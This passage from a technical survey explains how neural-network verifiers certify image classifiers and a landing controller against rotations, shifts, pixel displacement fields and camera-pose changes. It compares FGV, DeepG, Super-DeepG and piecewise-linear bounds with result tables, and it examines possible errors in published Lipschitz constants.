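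The researchers split the range without running a separate proof for every piece. The verifier computes the range of every neuron for each piece. It then merges these ranges and builds one linear relaxation that all the pieces share. The researchers call this implicit splitting, while explicit splitting runs a full proof for each piece. Their best results combine the two, with 100 implicit pieces in each half-degree explicit piece. The table gives the average certified angle, again for one randomly chosen wrong class per image.

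| Network | No splitting | 10 implicit pieces | Both kinds | Error found at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, two-layer dense | 0.63° | 2.5° | 46.2° | 51.4° |
| Traffic signs, dense | 0.04° | 0.21° | 31.5° | 33.4° |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008° | 0.04° | 10.7° | 30.8° |

Implicit splitting cannot fully replace explicit splitting. Mohapatra and colleagues prove that if a verifier based on linear relaxations certifies a set of images in one pass, it also certifies every weighted average of those images. But the average of two rotated copies of a handwritten 3 can look like an 8. A good network would classify it as an 8, so no single pass can certify both copies as a 3.

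Each additional transformation parameter multiplies the number of pieces. If each parameter's range is divided into 80 pieces, one parameter requires 80 proofs, two require 6,400, and five require about 3.3 billion. In practice, engineers have to split finely where the image changes quickly and coarsely elsewhere.

### FGV makes each piece cheap

Yang and colleagues' Fast Geometric Verifier (FGV) uses loose interval bounds but computes them fast enough to handle thousands of pieces. Earlier programs processed pixels one at a time because each new pixel's source region overlaps a different set of original pixels. FGV instead computes the interval weight of every original pixel for every new pixel in parallel on a graphics processor. Typically more than 99% of these weights are zero, and FGV stores only the others.

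The weights depend on the transformation and the image size but not on the image's content, so FGV computes them once and reuses them for every image of that size. For a batch of 256 MNIST images, FGV computed the rotation bounds in 0.0029 seconds, compared with 33 seconds for the program by Mohapatra and colleagues. On an ordinary processor, handling one image at a time, FGV took 0.25 seconds.

The table shows results for MNIST networks that the researchers trained for this verifier. The number of pieces follows from the interval sizes they report, and certified accuracy is measured on all 10,000 test images.

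| Largest change | Pieces | Time per image | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation 30° | 240 | 0.00045 s | 94.2% |
| Shift of 2 pixels in both directions | 6,400 | 0.0090 s | 89.8% |
| Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 3,200 | 0.0048 s | 92.6% |
| Shear 2%, rotation 2°, scaling 2%, contrast 2%, brightness 0.001 | 16,384 | 0.024 s | 96.3% |

The last row has five parameters but is still computationally feasible because the ranges are small and the researchers did not split contrast or brightness. With the first row's rotation range, the same interval sizes would require about 246,000 pieces.

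### Training networks for interval proofs

These results depend on the training as much as on the verifier. Yang and colleagues train a network with a two-part loss. For each batch of images, they choose a random parameter value θ, such as an angle. The first part measures the error on the images transformed by exactly θ. The second part measures the worst error that the interval bounds allow for any value between θ − ν and θ + ν, where ν is a small fixed radius. Because θ changes from batch to batch, the network gradually learns to have tight bounds over the whole range, although each training step covers only one short interval.

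The researchers compared this with three other kinds of training, using the same verifier for all. Each pair of numbers gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy.

| Training | MNIST, shifts of 2 pixels | CIFAR-10, rotation of 10° |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly transformed images | 99.4% / 0% | 83.7% / 0.04% |
| Transformed images with adversarial noise | 99.4% / 0% | 76.7% / 38.8% |
| Transformed images with pixel boxes | 98.5% / 82.6% | 62.2% / 46.4% |
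| Transformed images with geometric intervals | 99.2% / 89.8% | 80.5% / 63.2% |

As in the bias-field experiments, a certified accuracy of 0% may only reflect loose bounds, so the comparison between the last two rows is more informative. A pixel box of fixed size allows the same change at every pixel, while the width of a geometric interval depends on how bright the surrounding pixels are and how far the source position can move. In the black background of a digit, for example, the interval has zero width. With geometric intervals, the network therefore has to be robust to fewer changes that a rotation or shift could not cause, which probably helps it keep more of its accuracy.

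Increasing ν usually raises certified accuracy and lowers ordinary accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, a dataset with 200 classes, certified accuracy for 2% scaling rose from 9.4% to 16.5% over the tested range of ν, while ordinary accuracy fell from 28.5% to 25.2%. The larger of two networks reached 32.2% ordinary accuracy and 17.4% certified accuracy for rotations of up to 5 degrees. These images are only 56 by 56 pixels after cropping.

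### A steering network under small rotations

Yang and colleagues also applied the method to a network that predicts a steering angle from a road photograph. Here the proof bounds the predicted angle instead of showing that a class label stays the same. For each photograph, FGV bounds the steering angle on every piece of the image rotation range from −2 to 2 degrees and returns an interval that contains all of these bounds. With pieces of 0.001 degrees, each photograph requires 4,000 runs, which took about 0.11 seconds.

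| Training | Average error | Certified error | Width of the certified interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 6.07° | 97.56° | 180° |
| With dropout | 4.85° | 96.65° | 178° |
| With geometric intervals | 5.36° | 8.05° | 5.43° |

The certified error is the average distance from the correct steering angle to the farther of the lower and upper limits. The special training makes these limits useful and gives a lower ordinary error than plain training. Without it, the proven limits span almost the full range from hard left to hard right. Dropout, which randomly switches off neurons during training, gives the lowest ordinary error but barely tightens the proven limits.

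The proof does not quite cover a tilted camera, because the researchers appear to rotate each frame after the software has cropped it to 640 by 280 pixels and resized it to 200 by 66. Resizing shrinks the height more than the width, so a 2-degree rotation of the small image tilts the horizon by about 2.7 degrees and vertical lines by about 1.5 degrees in the camera frame's proportions. The rotation also fills the corners with black padding, where a tilted camera would record more of the scene.

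An engineer could fix both problems by rotating the full frame before cropping and resizing it. The crop and resize are affine, so they can follow the rotation bounds as an exact layer. However, pixels in the larger frame move further, so the pieces need to be shorter.

### When every pixel moves on its own

Heat haze or an uneven lens can distort an image in ways that a few parameters can't describe. *Efficient Certification of Spatial Robustness* (Ruoss, Baader and colleagues, 2020) models such changes as a vector field, which gives each pixel its own displacement of at most δ. The positions that pixels take their values from must stay inside the image.

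A 28 by 28 digit then has 1,568 displacement values, so parameter splitting is infeasible. But the pixel bounds are easy to compute. If a pixel can move by up to δ in each direction, with δ below 1, its source position lies in a square that the pixel grid cuts into four parts. Bilinear interpolation is linear along each edge of these parts, so the smallest and largest values occur at the parts' corners, and the verifier only has to compute nine values per pixel. Circular limits on the displacement are harder and require finding the roots of a fourth-degree polynomial.

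For grayscale images, the resulting box is exact. Every pixel can reach any value between its limits, and the pixels move independently, so each image in the box comes from some vector field. For rotation, by contrast, the box consists almost entirely of images that no rotation can produce. For colour images, the box is again too large because the three channels share one displacement.

Real distortions are usually smooth, but displacing each pixel independently can make an image look jagged. Ruoss and colleagues therefore add a second limit, γ, on how much the displacements of neighbouring pixels may differ in each direction. With γ = 0, the whole image shifts together. The verifier encloses each pixel value between two planes that depend on the pixel's displacement, and adds the limits on neighbouring displacements as linear constraints.

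The table shows the share of images certified for displacements of up to 0.4 pixels, on one small network per dataset. Mixed-integer programming was limited to five minutes per image.

| Smoothness limit γ | MNIST, DeepPoly | MNIST, mixed-integer | CIFAR-10, DeepPoly | CIFAR-10, mixed-integer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6% | 89% | 31% | 38% |
| 0.1 | 40% | 91% | 32% | 46% |
| 0.01 | 75% | 98% | 35% | 67% |
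| 0.001 | 77% | 99% | 37% | 69% |

The method also handled a residual network with 108,000 neurons, where mixed-integer programming certified 87% of images without the smoothness limit and 89% with γ = 0.1. Verification took an average of almost 20 minutes per image with the limit and about 7 without it.

Rotations and shifts are special cases of vector fields, but only very small ones fit within these limits. In a 28 by 28 image, a rotation of about 1.7 degrees moves the corner pixels by 0.4 pixels both horizontally and vertically. The displacements of neighbouring pixels then differ by about 0.03, so a proof with γ = 0.1 covers this rotation. A proof with γ = 0.01 covers rotations of only up to about 0.6 degrees.

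## Bounding the whole geometric transformation at once

The bounds in the previous section lose precision because each covers a single operation and the errors add up. Balunović and colleagues' system, DeepG, avoids this by treating each pixel of the transformed image as one function of the transformation parameters. For a rotation, it bounds this function with one straight line below its graph and one above. With several parameters, the lines become planes.

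DeepG only has to compute the pixel value at chosen parameters and bound how fast that value can change. A rotation followed by a contrast change therefore needs no separate rule for the product of the two unknowns.

### Fitting a line and making it sound

Balunović and colleagues work through one pixel of a handwritten digit that turns by an angle φ between 0 and π/4 radians (45 degrees). DeepG first computes the pixel's value G(φ) at a few random angles. It then looks for a line b + wφ that stays below all the samples and comes as close to them as possible on average:

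minimize the average of G(φᵢ) − (b + wφᵢ), subject to b + wφᵢ ≤ G(φᵢ) for every sample i

This is a linear program, a type of problem that standard solvers can solve exactly. For the example pixel, the solution is 1.07 − 0.90φ:

| Angle φ | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel value | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.44 |
| Fitted line | 0.98 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.44 |

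The line touches the first and last samples, but it is not yet a sound lower bound because its value at φ = 0 is 1.07, and no pixel value can exceed 1.

The second step limits how far the line can rise above the true curve. The violation at an angle φ is

f(φ) = 1.07 − 0.90φ − G(φ)

DeepG computes a Lipschitz constant L for f, an upper limit on how fast f can change. On an interval of width h with midpoint m, every angle is within h/2 of m, so f is at most f(m) + Lh/2.

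Suppose L = 3. For the whole range, the midpoint is about 0.39 and the violation there is about −0.2, so the limit is −0.2 + 3 × 0.39 = 0.97. This is far too loose, so DeepG splits the range and computes a limit for each part. At each step, it splits the part with the highest limit and discards parts that cannot contain the maximum. It stops when the highest limit is within a tolerance ε of the largest violation found so far. For the example pixel, DeepG finds a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02.

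The third step lowers the line by both amounts, so its intercept becomes 1.07 − 0.08 − 0.02 = 0.97. The resulting bound, 0.97 − 0.90φ, is sound for every angle in the range, including those that DeepG never sampled. DeepG computes the upper line in the same three steps.

DeepG still uses interval arithmetic, but only to compute L. If L is too large, the search splits more often and takes longer, but the final bound stays within ε of the best shift for that line.

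### What "asymptotically optimal" promises

Balunović and colleagues call their bounds asymptotically optimal. Their theorem compares DeepG's line with the best possible sound line, the one with the smallest average distance from the curve. For any δ > 0, given enough samples, the two average distances differ by less than δ + ε with high probability.

The probability applies only to how tight the bound is. The bound is sound whichever samples are chosen, because the shift accounts for every angle. The theorem does not give the number of samples required for a given δ.

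It also does not guarantee that a straight line can follow the curve closely. At φ = 0.4, the example pixel has a value of 0.92 and the sound lower bound is 0.61. More samples would not tighten this bound much, because the curve bends. Since DeepG bounds each pixel separately, the resulting set still contains images that no rotation produces.

In practice, a few samples suffice. For MNIST digits under rotations of up to 2 degrees combined with scaling of up to 5%, the researchers varied both settings:

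| Samples | Tolerance ε | Average distance between the bounds | Images certified | Time for the bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.032 | 54.8% | 1.1 s |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 96.5% | 1.2 s |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.006 | 97.8% | 4.9 s |
| 10,000 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 98.2% | 46.1 s |

Reducing the tolerance from 0.1 to 0.01 adds a tenth of a second and raises the certified share by more than 40 percentage points. The setting in the last row takes almost 40 times as long as the one in the second row and raises the certified share by less than two percentage points.

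### What DeepG certified

Balunović and colleagues ran the same verifier, DeepPoly, on DeepG's bounds and on the older interval bounds, with the same parameter splitting and roughly equal running times. They drew 100 test images per dataset and discarded those the network misclassified. The table gives the share of the remaining images each method certified.

| Dataset | Largest change | Interval bounds | DeepG |
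|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation 30° | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift of 2 pixels in both directions | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling 5%, rotation 5°, contrast 5%, brightness 0.01 | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling 20% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 10° | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation 2°, shear 2% | 0% | 54.2% |

Training affects these results too. For shifts of up to two pixels, DeepG certified 12% of MNIST images on an ordinarily trained network and 46.5% on one trained with randomly shifted images. Training with both shifted images and adversarial noise raised this to 77%. The noise probably helps because the bounds also include images that no shift produces, and the verifier has to rule out errors on those too.

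DeepG also worked on larger networks. On a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 neurons, it certified 91.1% of images for rotations of up to 2 degrees, compared with 1.3% for interval bounds. Computing the pixel bounds took about 25 seconds, while verification took an average of 528 seconds per image.

### Two lines instead of one

A bound made of several lines can follow a bent curve more closely than a single line can. In *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation*, Batten, Zheng and colleagues (2024) build the lower bound from the highest of several lines at each point, and the upper bound from the lowest. Their experiments use two lines.

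For the example pixel, the best single upper line for the five samples before any shift is 1.02 − 0.25φ. At φ = 0.7 this line gives 0.845, but the pixel's value is 0.44. The method splits the samples at φ = 0.4, where they lie furthest above the lower line, and fits a line to each half, requiring both lines to stay above all five samples. The left half gives the same line as before, and the right half gives 1.665 − 1.75φ, which equals 0.44 at φ = 0.7. The average distance between the upper bound and the samples falls from 0.105 to 0.003.

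A second line would not tighten the lower bound here. The samples bulge upwards, and no line that stays below the first and last samples can rise above the straight line between them.

The set of images stays convex, so the verifier can handle the whole parameter range in one run without splitting it, but it must support the extra linear constraints. Batten and colleagues used VENUS, a complete verifier based on mixed-integer programming, and tested 50 MNIST images per transformation without splitting. On a small convolutional network, the second line raised the share of images certified from 20% to 48% for rotations of up to 10 degrees, and from 0% to 32% for small shifts.

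With parameter splitting, the second line helps less because each short piece of the curve is already almost straight. On DeepG's MNIST rotation task, replacing DeepPoly with VENUS raised the certified share from 87.8% to 90.8%, and adding the second line raised it to 92.9%. On the CIFAR-10 task with rotation and shear, VENUS raised it from 54.2% to 65.0% and the second line raised it to 66.0%, so almost all of the gain on that task came from the verifier.

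*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) extended this method to changes in camera position. It also used two lines on both sides of the curve and processed pixels in parallel. For CIFAR-10 rotations of 5 degrees, the average time fell from 910 to 99 seconds. The area between the bounds shrank by about 1% at 5 degrees and 7% at 20 degrees.

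### Super-DeepG replaces the search with formulas

DeepG solves a separate linear program for each pixel and then searches for the largest violation one split at a time. Neither step suits a graphics processor, which is fastest when performing the same calculation on many numbers at once. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA present Super-DeepG, which redesigns both steps.

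The best lower line always touches at least one sample, since otherwise it could move up. Super-DeepG's new first step therefore tries each sample in turn. For a line through sample p, every sample to the right sets an upper limit on the slope, and every sample to the left sets a lower limit. The line's average distance from the samples depends only on its height at their average angle, so the best slope is the largest allowed if p lies to the left of that angle and the smallest allowed if p lies to the right.

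The average angle of the five samples above is 0.38. For a line through the first sample, the slopes to the other four are −0.10, −0.20, −0.475 and −0.90. The smallest of these is the upper limit on the line's slope, so the slope is −0.90, and the line is again 1.07 − 0.90φ. The last sample gives the same line, and no line through any of the middle three stays below all the samples.

The formula printed in the paper appears to have its two cases reversed, which looks like a slip in the text. For the first sample, it uses the slopes to samples on the left, but there are none. Choosing the wrong limit would only loosen the bound, because the shift comes afterwards.

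With d parameters, Super-DeepG tries every group of d + 1 samples, each of which determines a plane. Ten samples and two parameters give 120 groups. The number of groups grows quickly with more parameters, but ten samples were enough in the experiments on rotation.

To compute the shift, Super-DeepG divides the range into N equal parts, computes the violation at all the midpoints at once and adds L times half the width of a part. To match DeepG's tolerance, N must be at least

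L × (length of the range) / 2ε

For the example pixel, with L = 3 and ε = 0.02, this gives 59 parts. DeepG's search may examine fewer, but each split depends on the previous result. With d parameters, the grid has Nᵈ cells.

Super-DeepG adds the transformation to the network as a first layer in auto_LiRPA. The layer takes the angle as input, and its rule returns the two lines for every pixel, so it is a single abstract transformer for both rotation and interpolation. The verifier propagates these lines through the network to get bounds on the class scores that are also linear in the angle. Exact layers for cropping, resizing and normalization can follow this layer, as in the earlier sections.

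### Super-DeepG compared with DeepG

Cohen and colleagues compared the two systems on networks trained by Balunović and colleagues, using the first 100 test images of each dataset. The table gives certified accuracy as a share of all 100 images.

| Task | Length of each piece | Certified accuracy, DeepG | Certified accuracy, Super-DeepG | Time per image, DeepG | Time per image, Super-DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
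| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 1° | 98% | 98% | 210.72 s | 0.40 s |
| MNIST, rotation ±30° | 6° | 86% | 86% | 48.38 s | 1.14 s |
| CIFAR-10, rotation ±10° | 1° | 65% | 65% | 2,389.70 s | 7.58 s |
| CIFAR-10, scaling ±1% | 1% | 69% | 75% | 248.13 s | 0.83 s |
| MNIST, shift ±1 pixel in both directions | 0.2 pixels | 98% | 98% | 460.93 s | 1.34 s |

The MNIST network classified 98 of the 100 images correctly, so the result in the first row is the best possible. In the rotation test, the CIFAR-10 network classified 74 correctly. Super-DeepG still certified 65% with only ten samples per piece and took 1.90 seconds.

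In the first row, Super-DeepG is about 527 times faster than DeepG, but the systems ran on different hardware. Super-DeepG used an NVIDIA V100 graphics processor, while DeepG, which does not support graphics processors, used an older 20-core Intel processor. Cohen and colleagues note that their times for DeepG are slower than the original ones. The comparison therefore does not separate the effect of the new formulas from that of the faster chip.

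The samples are also small. If the 100 CIFAR-10 images were a random sample, a result of 65% would be compatible with a certified accuracy between about 55% and 74% on the full test set. This uncertainty matters less for comparing the two systems, because both were tested on the same images.

Shorter pieces helped more than a finer search. With 6-degree pieces, Batten and colleagues' method certified 91% of the MNIST images and Super-DeepG certified 86%. With 1-degree pieces, Super-DeepG certified 98% in 0.40 seconds. The published time for the two-line method is 28.3 seconds, but it was measured on different hardware.

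### When fast interval bounds are enough

FGV, the fast interval verifier from the previous section, relies on very short pieces. On the CIFAR-10 network above, which had no training designed for FGV, this was not enough:

| Verifier | Length of each piece | Certified accuracy | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGV | 0.002° | 6% | 0.57 s |
| FGV | 0.0002° | 19% | 5.39 s |
| FGV | 0.00002° | 23% | 44.40 s |
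| FGV | 0.000002° | 23% | 443 s |
| Super-DeepG | 1° | 65% | 1.90 s |

The last FGV row divides the range into ten million pieces. In exact arithmetic, dividing the range ever more finely should eventually certify every image that the network classifies robustly with some margin. Cohen and colleagues do not explain why FGV stops at 23%, but rounding may be the cause, because near 10 degrees a piece of 0.000002 degrees is only about twice the gap between neighbouring single-precision numbers.

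The difference disappears on networks trained for FGV. Cohen and colleagues tested these networks on 10,000 images. For MNIST rotations of up to 30 degrees, both verifiers certified about 94%, and FGV was 85 times faster. For CIFAR-10 rotations of up to 10 degrees, both certified about 63% in roughly one second per image. An engineer who can retrain the network may therefore not need the tighter bounds.

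Cohen and colleagues also tested a TinyImageNet classifier from the 2024 verification competition that had no geometric training. It classified 59 of the first 100 test images correctly. For rotations of up to 5 degrees, Super-DeepG certified 18% in 3.73 seconds per image, using 500 pieces. FGV certified 10% in about 10 seconds per image and ran out of memory with shorter pieces. If the 100 images were a random sample, Super-DeepG's result would be compatible with a true rate of about 12% to 27%. Super-DeepG certified 36% for scaling of up to 2% and 48% for shear of up to 2%, compared with 35% and 47% for FGV, and was about three times faster.

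### Is the Lipschitz constant large enough?

All of these methods are sound only if the Lipschitz constant they use is large enough. If it is too small, the shifted line may still cross the curve, and the verifier could then report a false property as proved. An overestimate only makes the bounds looser or the search slower.

Super-DeepG takes its code for this constant from Batten and colleagues. Durand and colleagues reimplemented the same method and checked that their version gave bit-identical results at several stages before they changed it. They then made two corrections to the constant:

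- **Half-pixel corrections.** These make the gradients exact. An error of half a pixel in the position can make a gradient too large or too small.
- **Omitted candidates.** The code finds the steepest slope by comparing several candidate parameter values, and the earlier version left some out. Leaving out a candidate can only make the maximum smaller, which is the unsafe direction.

Durand and colleagues do not say which candidates were missing. For a rotation, they could be the angles inside the range at which the source position moves fastest. For the pixel at (3, 4) from the previous section, the horizontal source position moves at 4.6 pixels per radian at −60 degrees and 4 at 0 degrees, but reaches 5 in between. On a piece of 1 degree, the speeds at the ends and the peak differ by less than 0.01%, so omitting these angles would matter mainly for long ranges.

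An update to the paper on 23 April 2026 lists two further corrections to "the PWL code", which implements the two-line method. One adds a missing term to the interpolation, and the other adds the slope of the fitted line to the Lipschitz constant. It is unclear from the update whether the errors were in the original code or only in the reimplementation.

In the proposition of their 2024 paper, Batten and colleagues correctly define the constant as the steepest slope of the whole violation function, which includes the fitted line. But when they explain how they compute the constant, they say it depends only on the transformation and the interpolation.

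Suppose the fitted line falls by 0.9 per radian while the pixel brightens by 1.5 per radian. The violation then changes by 2.4 per radian. On an interval of width 0.1 with a violation of 0.02 at the midpoint, the violation reaches 0.02 + 2.4 × 0.05 = 0.14 at one end. If the constant left out the line's slope, it would be 1.5 and the computed limit would be 0.095. Shifting the line down by 0.095 would leave it 0.045 too high at that end.

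This error arises only when a pixel both brightens and darkens over the range. If the pixel only darkens, the line also falls, and the two slopes partly cancel.

Another gap in the algorithm printed in the 2024 paper is that it returns the largest violation it has sampled without adding the tolerance ε. If the code shifts the line by this amount alone, the bound can be wrong by up to ε, which was 0.01 in some of the experiments. Both DeepG and the version by Durand and colleagues add the tolerance.

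None of this proves that a published certificate is false, and neither Durand and colleagues nor Cohen and colleagues report a false one. DeepG, as Balunović and colleagues describe it, bounds the gradient of the whole violation function, so the missing slope does not affect it.

The Super-DeepG paper is dated 28 April 2026, five days after the update, and does not mention the corrections. Cohen and colleagues do not say which version of the code they used or whether they add the line's slope themselves. Super-DeepG agrees with DeepG on most tasks, which is reassuring but does not establish that its bounds are sound, because a slightly unsound bound would rarely change the number of certified images.

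The missing slope can cause only a small error. In a 28 by 28 image, a pixel's value can change by at most about 27 per radian under rotation, and the fitted line cannot be steeper than that. With 1-degree pieces, each split into 250 parts, the bound could be wrong by less than 0.001, a quarter of a camera step. The error from the missing interpolation term has no such simple limit, because that term could change the pixel values themselves.

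Adding the line's slope to the constant would remove the first doubt with almost no loss of precision. For the other errors, an engineer can compute each pixel's value at many closely spaced angles and check that the value stays within its bounds and its slope never exceeds the constant. Durand and colleagues validated their own constants in a similar way. This test can expose a wrong constant, but proving that the constant holds at every angle requires a correct derivation.

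## Camera position and scene parameters as the input

Rotating a photograph in its own plane reproduces only one camera movement, a roll about the line of sight. When a camera turns to the side, one side of the image stretches and the other shrinks. When it moves forward, nearby objects grow faster than distant ones. No rotation, shift, scaling or shear of the photograph can reproduce either change.

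The input of the verified model can instead be the camera's pose, meaning its position and orientation. The property to verify might be that a classifier recognizes a sign from every position within 10 centimetres of the original. The hard part is computing the image from the pose, because a photograph doesn't record how far away each object was.

### From camera pose to homography

The pinhole model assumes that all light enters the camera through a single point. An object at distance X to the right, Y down and Z ahead of this point appears in the image at

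a = fX/Z and b = fY/Z

where a and b are measured from the image centre and f is the focal length in pixels.

If the camera moves, the same point P = (X, Y, Z) has the coordinates RP + t relative to the new pose. R is a rotation matrix and t is a shift. In general, the point's new place in the image depends on the unknown distance Z. A flat object removes this unknown. All its points satisfy n·P + d = 0, where n is the direction perpendicular to the surface and d is a constant, so −(n·P)/d equals 1. Multiplying t by this 1 gives

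RP + t = RP − t(n·P)/d = (R − tnᵀ/d)P

One 3 by 3 matrix therefore converts every point of the object. Doubling a point's distance along the same line of sight doubles the result, and this factor cancels when the camera model divides by the new depth. The new image position thus depends only on the old one. Such a mapping between two views of a plane is called a homography.

Durand and colleagues use this formula to verify networks against camera motion. As with image rotation, their software works backwards, finding the source in the original photograph for each pixel of the new view. If the camera turns sideways by an angle ψ (a yaw), the source of the pixel at (a, b) is

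a₀ = f(f sin ψ + a cos ψ) / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

b₀ = fb / (f cos ψ − a sin ψ)

Let f = 100 and ψ = 5°. The pixel at (30, 20) takes its value from (39.8, 20.6), and the pixel at (−30, 20) takes its value from (−20.7, 19.6). The first source point is 9.8 pixels to the right of its pixel and the second 9.3. The vertical coordinate increases by 0.6 for the first and decreases by 0.4 for the second.

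### Where the denominator reaches zero

The denominator, which is constant in an affine transformation, here depends on the angle and reaches zero when tan ψ = f/a. For the pixel at (30, 20), this happens at 73.3 degrees, where the pixel's line of sight runs parallel to the original image plane and never meets it. As the angle increases past this value, the source position given by the formula jumps from far to the right of the photograph to far to the left.

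The bounding method relies on a Lipschitz constant. Near the critical angle, the source position moves arbitrarily fast as the angle changes, so no finite constant covers a range of angles that includes the critical one. Black padding keeps the pixel black there, but it doesn't solve the problem, because the method computes its constant from how fast the source position moves.

Durand and colleagues exclude the critical angle from the permitted range. In their experiments, this angle lay between 72 and 90 degrees for every pixel, while the largest yaw they tested was 20 degrees. They then compute piecewise-linear bounds on each pixel's value, using the corrected version of the two-line method from the previous section.

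### Certified shares for six camera movements

A pose has six parameters, three angles and three distances. Durand and colleagues varied one parameter at a time on 100 test images per dataset and passed the bounds to the verifier VENUS. The table gives the percentage of images certified for one network per dataset. GTSRB is a collection of traffic-sign photographs.

| Camera movement | Range | Effect on the image | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
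|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roll | 0 to 5° | Rotation | 61 | 69 | 0 |
| Pitch (tilting up or down) | 0 to 5° | Perspective | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| Yaw | 0 to 5° | Perspective | 25 | 7 | 0 |
| Forward or back | 0 to 1 m | Perspective | 50 | 21 | 0 |
| Sideways | 0 to 1 m | Shear | 73 | 83 | 0 |
| Up or down | 0 to 1 m | Vertical scaling | 53 | 24 | 0 |

The researchers attribute the better results for roll and sideways movement to both being affine, like the changes developers often apply to training images. This is probably not the whole explanation, because vertical camera movement is also affine by their formulas, yet its results are close to those for forward movement.

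The guarantees for angles and distances also depend on different assumptions. When a camera only turns, t is zero and the plane drops out of the formula, so the result holds for scenes of any shape if the focal length is correct. The researchers had to estimate the focal length for the benchmark images, and chose values that gave reasonable angles.

The distance results assume a level camera above flat ground, so sideways movement shears the image. A traffic sign facing the camera would shift without shearing. The formula also moves the upper half of the image, where a level camera sees no ground. For a handwritten digit or a photograph of a dog, "1 metre" therefore specifies an amount of distortion, not a physical distance.

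The paper gives the sideways case both as a matrix and as a formula for the source position, and the two disagree. The formula divides one term by the focal length, where the matrix correctly divides by the camera's height, and the printed gradient has the same error. Anyone who reimplements this case should derive it again.

### "Not certified" does not mean "not robust"

The zeros for GTSRB don't prove that the network fails whenever the camera moves, because 178 of the at most 600 queries (six movements on 100 images) timed out. Durand and colleagues do not break the timeouts down by movement. For yaw on a larger CIFAR-10 network, VENUS certified 6% of the images and timed out on another 50%, so the true share could be far higher.

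Even a completed query may not show whether the network is robust, because the counterexample could be an image within the bounds that no camera pose produces. Showing that the network is not robust requires finding an actual camera angle at which it makes a mistake, for example by testing many angles in the range.

The same caution applies to larger movements. On MNIST, the certified share falls quickly as the yaw range grows:

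| Largest yaw | 1° | 2° | 3° | 4° | 5° | 10° | 15° | 20° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images certified | 76% | 68% | 57% | 41% | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Some of this fall is real, since a larger range includes harder images. But a larger range also loosens the bounds. The researchers name parameter splitting as the usual remedy, though they appear not to have used it here.

### What fills the edge of the image

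A camera that turns to the right sees part of the scene that the original photograph doesn't contain. The software has to invent these pixels, and Durand and colleagues tested five ways of doing so for yaw on CIFAR-10:

| Yaw range | Black | Gray | Repeated edge pixels | Mirrored image | Opposite side of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2.5° | 34% | 33% | 42% | 42% | 35% |
| 0 to 5° | 7% | 7% | 8% | 9% | 7% |

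For the smaller range, repeating or mirroring the image raises the certified share by eight percentage points over black padding. The researchers suggest this is because a stark border makes the image unlike the training data. For the larger range, the padding methods differ by one or two images out of 100. Mirrored padding didn't change the GTSRB result either, so black borders don't explain the zeros there.

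As with image rotation, transforming a wider photograph and cropping it afterwards would avoid the invented pixels for small movements.

### A runway classifier and a very small movement

The researchers also trained a network to tell whether a runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They used images from LARD, a dataset of landing approaches, reduced to 32 by 32 pixels. The network classified 594 of 656 test images correctly. They applied random rotations and perspective changes during training, but did not use a method for making the network provably robust.

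The researchers certified 16% of the images for camera movements of 10 centimetres and 1% for rotations of 1 degree. They see this as a sign that robustness to camera motion is difficult to achieve, even for a simple classifier.

The result for 10 centimetres is surprisingly low. If a camera 100 metres above the runway moves 10 centimetres sideways, the source positions move by only 0.016 pixels, even at the top and bottom of the small image, so no pixel value can change by more than 0.016. But the bounding method also widens every bound by its tolerance, which was 0.01 in the benchmark experiments. If the runway experiment used the same setting, the verifier also had to rule out errors from pixel noise almost as large as the effect of the movement. Repeating the experiment with a smaller tolerance would show how much of the failure comes from the network.

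A 1-degree rotation is a larger change. With a 60-degree field of view, a 1-degree yaw moves the small image by about half a pixel.

### A landing camera built from ReLUs

*NNLander-VeriF* (Santa Cruz and Shoukry, 2022) computes the whole image from the aircraft's position, whereas a homography starts from a photograph. The runway consists of two straight lines, 3,000 metres long and 40 metres apart. The camera produces a 16 by 16 black-and-white image in which a pixel is 1 if a runway line passes through it and 0 otherwise.

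ReLU networks can't divide by a variable depth exactly, so the researchers describe the aircraft's position differently. Instead of metres, they use the image coordinates of a runway line's two endpoints, (ζ₁, ζ₂) and (ζ₃, ζ₄), and add a fifth number, ζ₁ζ₄ − ζ₂ζ₃. To find out whether the line crosses an edge of a pixel, the model checks two things:

1. Do the endpoints of the runway line lie on opposite sides of the edge?
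2. Do the endpoints of the edge lie on opposite sides of the runway line?

Each check compares the signs of two numbers that are linear in the five coordinates. Two numbers p and q have the same sign exactly when |p + q| − |p| − |q| = 0, and ReLUs can compute absolute values. The complete camera model needs 68 ReLUs per pixel for each line, or 34,816 in total. It goes in front of the network that steers the aircraft, and an ordinary verifier analyzes the combined network.

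This model can't produce exactly the same images as the pinhole camera, although the researchers state that it does, because a camera pixel jumps from 0 to 1 when the line enters it and the output of a ReLU network changes continuously. For p = 3 and q = −2, the sign test gives −4, and for p = 0.01 and q = −2 it gives −0.02. The model therefore produces graded values near the jump instead of exactly 0 or 1.

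To verify a landing, Santa Cruz and Shoukry divide the new coordinates into 4,096 cubes. For each cube, they first calculate how far the steering command may deviate from its value at the centre before the aircraft could reach an unsafe state. The verifier then checks that the combined network stays within this limit throughout the cube. This check took an average of 76 seconds per cube. They found the controller safe over a horizon of 20 steps of 0.1 seconds each.

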